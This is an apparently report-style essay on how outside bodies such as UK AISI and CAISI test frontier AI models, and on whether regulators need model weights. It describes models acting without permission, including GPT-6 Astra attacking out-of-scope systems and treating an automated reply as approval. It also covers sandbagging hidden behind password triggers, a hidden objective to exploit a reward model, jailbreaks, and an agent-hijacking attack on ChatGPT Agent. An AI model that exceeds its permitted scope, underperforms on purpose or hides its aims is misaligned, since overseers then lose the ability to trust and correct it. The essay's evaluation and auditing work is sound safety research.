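UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. Models had also begun to outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and to help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. Researchers can show that last effect without looking inside the model, because they need only participants, a laboratory and a model that answers the participants' questions.

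The best-known result came in April 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute then gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

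The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The result may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. A larger testing budget would help with that, but deeper access to the model would not.

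In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement likely. Both versions had the same name. If a regulator had copied the weights in April and tested them slowly, its findings would have been out of date within weeks.

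Small differences between models mean little in these tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. But UK AISI's own posts report a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in April, and three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 in May. The institute may have repeated some runs or changed the set of tasks.

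A later result is much less ambiguous. UK AISI has built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Two newer OpenAI models beat it in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least about 78%.

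However, a setup error started both models further inside the network than UK AISI intended, so the runs are poor evidence about whether a model could break in from outside. The NCSC's Peter Haigh also warned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so the 23 successes together cost roughly $6,700. Supplying a test that the models could not pass was harder than paying for the runs. UK AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said the models got through it the first time they were tested. A regulator that paid for custody of the weights would still need people who can build the next range.

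### What models do without permission

A model's ability to hack is separate from its willingness to attack systems that its instructions place off limits. UK AISI came across the problem of willingness partly by accident. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges with live internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

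In September, UK AISI published a test of such behaviour that ran entirely inside a simulation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Unclear instructions may explain some of these attacks, but not all, because GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

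GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI must therefore have been able to read at least some of the model's reasoning. Such access would help a regulator interpret the attacks, because misunderstanding the reply is a different fault from recognising that it was not real approval and proceeding anyway.

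UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may have detected signs that its surroundings were not real and behaved differently, so 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what it would do elsewhere. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, because a model that does nothing wrong in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as 3%.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, has a section on cases where the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Written reasoning can reveal a model's awareness of grading only if the model puts that awareness into words. OpenAI cautions in the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

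### Safeguards and finished products

Testers need to leave a developer's safeguards on to measure how well they work. UK AISI has timed how long its staff take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

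Weights would help with only part of this work. A tester who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt would most weaken the model's trained refusals, which is faster than trial and error. But the weights do not include the filters around the model. UK AISI has had some access to safeguards outside the model. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which customers cannot inspect.

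CAISI found its most concrete flaws in a finished product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The two organizations worked together on it in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system's design, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

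OpenAI wrote this account to show that the collaboration works, but it has little reason to invent security flaws in its own product. To find those flaws, CAISI needed both conventional security specialists and people who understand AI agents. It also needed the complete product, because the weights alone would not have given it a product to break into.

### The access behind the results

Developers gave the institutes more access than paying customers get. UK AISI told CyberScoop that it was standard in its hacking tests to disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the purpose is to measure underlying capability. UK AISI did not say in its April post what form of access it had to Mythos Preview, although the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* mentions early access. If the institute followed its usual practice, the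 filters were probably off in that test too.

| Test | Access the developer is known to have given |
|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product |
| UK AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early access |
| UK AISI on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Hacking filters off, in configurations that are not on sale |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release version, hacking filters off, at least some of the model's reasoning |
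| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy range | Pre-release version, hacking safeguards off |
| CAISI's evaluations generally | Some unreleased models; often reduced or removed safeguards |

Switching off a filter does not turn a model into a helpful-only version, because the model is still trained to refuse. This was probably an advantage in the September test, since UK AISI wanted to see how the model itself would behave. In a capability test, the remaining refusals can lower the score. The American government says that many of the models CAISI receives have "reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean either that their filters are off or that they are helpful-only versions.

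The testers may also have had access that these results do not reflect. A developer could let an institute record activations or fine-tune a model under a confidential agreement, and readers could not tell from a published success rate on a hacking range. However, all the findings above are based on what the models wrote and did.

CAISI's record is harder to judge because much of it is not public. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, and that its agreements also allow further testing after release. NIST (2026) adds that evaluators from across government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

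Classified testing may be the closest the American government has come to custody of a closed model. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so testing a model on one may require installing it there. A copy of the weights would then be on a government-controlled network, even if the developer or a cloud company still ran the software. NIST's announcement does not describe the arrangement, and testers could instead handle the classified material separately from the model.

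### The American request to go first

UK AISI's access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the institute did not get access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. He also said that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

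Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

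Even a polite request of this kind can use up most of the time before a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model five weeks before its planned release. If the US government takes the full 30 days that Trump's June executive order allows, UK AISI would have five days left. It could test the model on a few hacking ranges, but it would struggle to investigate anything unexpected.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). When Bloomberg asked him how long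 the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The public dispute ended within about three weeks, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is known to have missed. But having more money than any comparable body and years of good relations with both companies did not protect the institute from a decision in Washington.

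A British right to demand weights might not have protected it either. Ministers could have enforced the law, but the developers would have faced contradictory demands from London and their own government. The American government had already gone further than a request earlier in the year, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Copies of older weights would have been no substitute, since the dispute was about new models.

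### Whether weights would have added anything

This record gives some support to the view that a public body can do useful work without weights. UK AISI measured a steep rise in hacking ability and caught a model attacking systems without permission. CAISI broke into a product that OpenAI had already tested. The institutes also relied on prompting in their published work on open-weight models, even though they could have worked with those weights directly without asking anybody. So a lack of weights does not seem to have been the main limit on what they published.

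However, testers who work by prompting can find only what prompting reveals, and they can't tell from their successes what they missed. This matters more when a model fails a test than when it succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, so it can evidently do so, whatever anyone might find in its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which could mean that it lacks the skill, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it deliberately underperformed. Further training is one way to tell these explanations apart. UK AISI has studied deliberate underperformance separately.

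Regulators often need negative results most, because a developer about to release a model will usually argue that the model cannot do something dangerous. A low score obtained through the developer's own interface is only moderate evidence for that claim. Positive results can justify a warning or a demand for stronger safeguards without the regulator examining the model's internals.

The institutes' good relations with developers also make their access look more dependable than a regulator's would be. A regulator investigating an unwilling developer could check whether the filters were really off by sending requests that the public version blocks. It would have more trouble confirming that the model it was testing was the one on sale, or that the company had not adjusted the model after seeing the first tests. Inspectors could confirm that the tested model was the one on sale by examining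 the weights on the developer's premises, if they could also trace which file the public service loads.

UK AISI also acknowledges that it designed the September simulation using information from earlier incidents, so its staff knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It called detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Weights would let testers search a model's internals as well as its behaviour for such failures, but these results offer no evidence that the search would succeed.

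## Finding hidden capabilities by further training

If a model fails a dangerous task, a tester can train it briefly on examples of the task and run the test again. A large improvement suggests that the first score understated the model's ability. A tester can't train a model just by sending it questions, so this method is one of the better arguments for giving regulators more than ordinary access.

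### Why a low score can mislead

Refusal is the easiest cause to spot because it is usually obvious in the transcripts. Weak prompting, such as wording the task badly or leaving out a tool the model needs, is harder to spot. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, cites METR findings that such choices changed scores on certain agent tasks much more than switching between model versions did.

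Sandbagging may leave no visible sign. A model could learn it by accident, for instance if its developer trains away explicit refusals and the model gives poor answers instead. A developer could also train a model to underperform on purpose, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Similarly, a developer may try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested several deletion methods against attacks meant to recover knowledge of biological hazards. None of the methods withstood all the attacks, and fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering the knowledge.

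Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked solutions, works against all three causes. Examples that answer harmful questions make the model less likely to refuse, and examples that use the right format and tools make up for a poor prompt. If the model is sandbagging, each correct solution trains it away from giving wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits tasks that nobody can demonstrate well, as long as someone can recognise a good result. But it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, so it may fail on a model that sandbags consistently.

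### Unlocking an ability or teaching it

A tester who improves a model by training it does not normally know how much ability the model already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. With the password, the models showed their full ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it further training recovered without the password.

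A single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems, which need long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

If a model's score rises sharply after training on one programming solution, most of the ability was probably there already, because one solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of different problems. Greenblatt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to test whether it knows French, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the knowledge. Training on ten thousand solved problems is closer to giving the model a dictionary, since the training may supply the ability being tested.

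There is no sharp line between unlocking an ability and teaching a new one, but the number of examples needed helps to tell them apart. On most of the tasks, 512 examples worked little better than four, as you would expect if training was unlocking an ability. A score that rises slowly over hundreds of examples looks more like learning. In a toy experiment, however, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. A deeply hidden ability could therefore look a little like a new one.

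How much this matters depends on who could train the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful uses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, so a regulator should count skills that training adds. Users of a closed model usually can't train it freely, so counting a skill that appears only after long training would overstate the danger, unless someone steals the weights.

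Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of up to 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever answered correctly. If a locked model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it produces a correct answer about once every 16 rounds, and the other 63 answers it trains on in that round are wrong.

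### UK AISI's auditing game

In December 2025, UK AISI published a harder test, which it ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team had the weights but did not know how the red team had made the models. It also had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest, for comparison.

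The red team made both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B. It trained them to imitate the small Llama model instead of telling them to do badly, so their mistakes looked like the real mistakes of a weaker model. Oak's password was almost invisible. Oak performed fully on hacking tasks if the description of its tools was indented by two spaces, and underperformed with the usual four.

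The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits to tempt the blue team into false accusations. The table shows the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
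| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model with useless layers added to make it look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mostly on black-box methods, reading transcripts with the help of AI agents and trying many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any raised a score suspiciously. It got only Oak right, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Prompting improved Cedar less than it improved some of the honest models.

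Deception probes did better, giving clearly higher readings on Cedar across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and they did not work on Oak. The blue team gave the probes little weight because it was unsure what they were measuring, though it would have done somewhat better by trusting them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and the team identified it correctly. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, but it now cleared Oak because it had no time to train on tasks that involve tools. Two of its five verdicts were correct.

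After the game, the researchers tried the same training on Oak with a hacking task. Its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain from training is a poor measure of how much capability a model was hiding.

False positives were the main weakness of training as a detector. Training on one example raised the honest Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the small Llama model's score on a reasoning test by as much. Under the rules, a model counted as sandbagging if the password raised its score by at least 10 points, so an honest model could gain as much from training as a sandbagging model gained from its password. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to near 100% because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by copying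 the example.

These false positives matter less if the regulator only wants to know how dangerous a model is. Training brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability on the task in question, and the regulator can act on the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. The regulator would need much better evidence than a 10-point gain to accuse a developer of building a model to deceive inspectors.

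The results depended heavily on the choice of examples. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because it sandbagged across subjects. Training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one subject could unlock another, but only when both were locked. A regulator may therefore need hacking examples to check for hidden hacking ability, and very sensitive examples to check for hidden weapons knowledge.

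Training the two sandbagging models to stop refusing did not help reveal their hidden capabilities, and mostly lowered their scores. Earlier studies had more success, but they often used training examples much closer to the tests.

The game used ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable error rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model could perform well whenever it detects training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. But it might have to reason about when to underperform, and an auditor who can read its written reasoning might notice.

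### Alternatives to training in 2026

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered hidden abilities without changing any weights. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with those when it was sandbagging, and found a direction that separated the two. During a test, they held the activations along that direction at the honest value. On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions.

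Their method could solve the problem of sensitive examples, because a direction they found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. Finding such a direction took only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers. But an auditor would first have to get a few honest answers out of the model, and models that had learned to sandbag in different ways needed different directions. The method also failed on models with circuit-breaking, a defence that diverts the model's activations every time it runs. Le and colleagues still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the weights.

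Probes have not clearly become more reliable since the game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) cites evidence that probe results vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss-120b from refusing requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the resulting model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk.

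Further training easily removed the refusals, cutting the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without much loss of ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the further-trained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. It scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. In separate tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

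Further training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed any of the attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, and its failures came mostly from poor use of time and tools, which extra hacking practice did not fix. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

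OpenAI wanted to release the model and used these results in deciding to do so, so a regulator has reason to repeat the work. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A regulator could now check much of this itself, because the weights are public and the model fits on one chip.

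Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so a tester without training equipment would have found most of the same danger using a browser and a version of gpt-oss that doesn't refuse. But only the training showed that a serious effort would add little more, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to allow a release.

### What one study would take on a trillion-parameter model

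A small supervised study is cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that outside researchers spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5 in an April 2026 evaluation. This account is second-hand, but the figure is plausible. The model has a trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*, and two eight-chip servers are enough to train an adapter for a model of that size. At $3 per chip-hour, $500 pays for both servers for about ten hours.

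Testing would cost more than training. A series of 2,000 hacking runs on two servers costs about $3,300, by the earlier estimate. A careful study might need ten such series, or about $33,000 of testing, to cover the original model, several trained versions and an honest model for comparison.

Reinforcement learning is far more expensive because the model has to make many more attempts. OpenAI used 264 hacking challenges for training. If a government team used the same number and the model made 16 attempts at each challenge in each of 20 passes, it would make 84,480 attempts. At the same price per attempt, these would cost about $140,000, and updating the weights would add at least $10,000. The first training settings rarely work, so the team should budget for five rounds of training, or $750,000 in all. That is 5% of CAISI's $15 million and less than 1% of UK AISI's budget. Wallace and colleagues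 assumed an attacker might spend a seven-figure sum, which is not far above this estimate, but they did not report what their own study cost.

Two servers would need four months for one round of training. Sixteen could finish it in about 15 days if the speed rose in proportion.

The data would take more effort than the chips. A team needs one set of tasks for training, another for deciding when to stop, and a third, new to the model, for the final test. Hacking competitions supply plenty of tasks, but their solutions are often online, so OpenAI had to block the websites that contained them. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write more than 100 laboratory protocols from their own experience and kept the best 52. Another 12 experts then took the test to provide a human score. If each protocol took a day to write and each of the 12 experts needed two days, the test would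 have taken more than 124 days of expert work.

Hacking challenges are easy to grade because the model either finds the hidden text or does not. Long biology answers need a marking scheme written by experts and another model to apply it. Someone then has to check the marks, because reinforcement learning will push the model towards any kind of answer that the grader wrongly marks highly.

OpenAI's study had five authors, who thanked eight colleagues for help such as designing the hacking tests or fine-tuning the model. They also had OpenAI's existing training software, which a government team would have to borrow or build. A reasonable team might have two engineers who can train a model across many servers, a researcher to choose the methods and analyse the results, a developer for the test environments and two subject experts. Employing these six people for three months would cost $375,000,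 assuming a full cost of $250,000 each per year. Computing and salaries together would cost about $1.1 million. UK AISI could do this several times a year, and CAISI could afford it once or twice. The AI Office would have more trouble finding the six people than the money.

### Three routes to the same finding

No published experiment seems to have tried all three routes on one model, but the studies above suggest how they compare.

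| | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning API | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past refusals | Yes, if the developer did the job well | Yes, if the developer accepts the examples | Yes |
| Gets past sandbagging | Probably not | Often, with examples of the task itself | Often, and with more methods to try |
| Who can see the examples | The developer, unless it switches off its logs | The developer, in most set-ups | Only the public body |
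| Machines the public body needs | None | None | From two servers to 16 or more |
| Main reason to doubt a low score | The model may still be underperforming | The developer controls the training software | The copy may be faulty |

A helpful-only version is the natural place to start. It requires no training staff, and the gpt-oss study suggests that it can reveal most of a model's danger when refusals are the main obstacle. Charnock and colleagues add that access to the model's written reasoning can help distinguish underperformance from a real limit. But the auditing game suggests that removing refusals does not remove sandbagging, so a regulator that gets a low score from a helpful-only version can rule out refusals as the cause but not sandbagging.

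A fine-tuning API could have supported the blue team's most successful method, which needed only one example per test. The regulator would have to be able to choose the number of training passes, keep the intermediate versions and include tool use in its examples. The developer would have to accept examples that its filters might normally block, and these would show the developer what the regulator suspected. The developer would also be taking a risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who fine-tune a model can learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that a leak would help attackers.

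Holding the weights lets a regulator work in secret and choose its own methods, but it then has to do all the engineering. Those benefits don't justify the work when fine-tuning involves only a handful of examples on an unclassified subject. The auditing game is good evidence against the claim by BSA, a trade association, that regulators don't need fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that they need their own copy of the weights.

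Whether a regulator can use further training in practice may depend on how much time it has. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, and did not finish. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A team of four with its examples ready might manage a small supervised test in that time, but it would not have time for reinforcement learning.

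### Questions that need unrestricted training

To find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make a model, a tester must be free to do what the attacker would do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before a developer releases weights. It also lists attacks that a fine-tuning API would not normally allow, such as removing parts of the network or merging the model with another. A regulator would need the same freedom to check a developer's claim that its safeguards survive tampering. With a closed model, the test results matter mainly for deciding how well the developer must protect the weights.

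A fine-tuning API can also disprove a developer's claim to have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model, if training on a few examples brings the knowledge back. If it doesn't, the regulator can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or the API was too limited to recover it. The regulator would need to try stronger methods before accepting the claim, and even then it could say only that the methods it tried had failed.

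Unrestricted training is also the best way to study whether a model resists training. If reinforcement learning finds no good answers to reward, the tester has to inspect the attempts from each round, change how the model explores, and mix in worked solutions to see whether the score suddenly rises. An ordinary fine-tuning API doesn't allow this, because it returns only a finished model and perhaps a few summary figures. None of these experiments strictly requires the regulator to hold the weights, since a developer could let inspectors run their own training code on its machines. But the inspectors would need to control the training and have enough of the developer's processors for weeks of work.

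## What interpretability can tell an outside auditor

Unlike further training, which tests what a model can do, interpretability methods examine what it represents internally. Researchers have tried these methods on many models in which they had planted a secret. The methods gave auditors some useful leads, but clever prompting usually revealed more. Their error rates are also too uncertain for a regulator to base a penalty on interpretability findings alone.

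### How probes, sparse autoencoders and steering work

An auditor trains a lie-detecting probe on activations recorded at one layer while the model lies and while it replies honestly. The probe turns each list of activations h into a score s = w·h + b, where w is a list of numbers and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until lies score higher than honest replies. At a layer with 8,000 activations, the probe has only 8,001 numbers to learn, so a laptop can train it. Those numbers are still enough to separate a few hundred examples almost perfectly, even if the labels are random. The auditor therefore has to judge the probe on examples it was not trained on.

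If the probe does well on new examples, the auditor has evidence only that activations differ between lies and honest answers in similar replies, and that the probe detects the difference at a measured rate. This is only a correlation, and the auditor has to decide what to look for before training the probe.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labelled examples, so it can find things the auditor never thought of. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, h, as a mixture of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes the features as f = max(0, W₁h + b₁) and rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such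 as "AI regulation".

An auditor can claim that a certain feature is active on a certain input. But the feature's label is a guess, and the feature may respond to several unrelated subjects or have no influence on the answer. OpenAI warns that when researchers compare two versions of a model, the features that differ most may not cause the difference in behaviour. It proposes estimating each feature's effect on an output score y as fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation. This is roughly how much y would fall if the feature were switched off.

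Sparse autoencoders need far more computing resources than probes. With 16 features for each of 8,000 activations, W₁ and W₂ contain about two billion numbers in total for a single layer. If the auditor trains on a billion tokens, storing the activations at two bytes each takes 16 TB, as much as the memory needed to fine-tune every weight of a trillion-weight model.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behaviour. The auditor computes a direction v by subtracting the average activation over dishonest replies from the average over honest ones. During a new run, the software replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. If the model's behaviour changes, and pushes of the same size in random directions don't change it, the auditor can claim that v influences the behaviour. But the activations may never move that far along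 v without steering, and a strong push can make the model write things that are false.

None of the three methods requires a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists them among techniques that work with access to individual layers. A developer could send an auditor recorded activations or run the auditor's steering directions on its own machines.

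### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The model did odd things that the reward model supposedly scored highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions this exercise as a case where researchers treated lie detection as a question of access.

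The API team's failure is weak evidence about the value of weights. Only that team lacked them, and if one of the four teams was bound to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. That team also lacked the training data. Anthropic had planted the objective partly by training the model on synthetic documents that described 52 flaws in reward models, so a team that searched the data could find the explanation in plain English.

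The interpretability work in the game also depended on the data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that the original sparse autoencoder had been trained on the same synthetic documents as the model. They rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and used an autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. Prompting methods failed on their version. Two that had produced hints in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game produced almost none.

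The ordinary autoencoder had a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws, for instance when it recommended a film for no reason or wrote "31.0 days". This is encouraging for auditors who have weights but no training data. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and they found the feature by running the autoencoder over prompts from their own training set and examining the 20 most active features. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on technical subjects such as chemistry. A team without the researchers' knowledge might have overlooked it, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped such a team.

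Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls both the data search and the interpretability tools key to solving it. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the puzzle to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

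So the training data explain at least part of the teams' success, but the game can't show how much. Rerunning the game with one group that has only the weights and another that has only the data would help. For now, a regulator that demands weights would be wise to demand the training data too, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists alongside them. The data would probably help less with a real model than they did in the game, because a real model is unlikely to have learned its fault from documents that describe it.

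### How much access a lie detector needs

Goyal and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to separate the effect of access from that of other resources. They varied how far into a model the auditor could look, how many examples the auditor had, and how large a probe the auditor could train. For lie detection, they used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told each model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

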